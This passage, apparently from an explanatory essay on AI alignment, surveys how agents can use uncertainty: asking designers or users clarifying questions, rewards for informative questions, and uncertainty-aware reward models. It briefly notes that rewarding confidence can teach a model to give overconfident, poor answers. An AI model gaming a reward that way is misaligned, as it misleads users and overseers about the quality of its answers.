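An agent that is uncertain about its reward can also ask the designer questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected to be essential. Recent work on language models addresses a related problem, uncertainty about the user's request rather than about the reward used in training. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reports numerical measures of its uncertainty at every step so that it can recognise when a goal leaves something out.

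*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions, using a simulated user who knows the real intention. One part of the reward measures how informative each question is. A model that never asks questions can't learn from this part, so the reward also includes a bonus for asking when the request is ambiguous. The model gets no such bonus for staying silent when the request is clear. One question about the price of nitrogen would have been enough for the maize agent, but the agent would have needed a reason to doubt that nitrogen was free.

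Developers can also use doubt by lowering the reward when its value is uncertain. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, which developers can use as a penalty during reinforcement learning. It also warns against rewarding a model simply for being confident, because the model may learn to give overconfident, poor answers.
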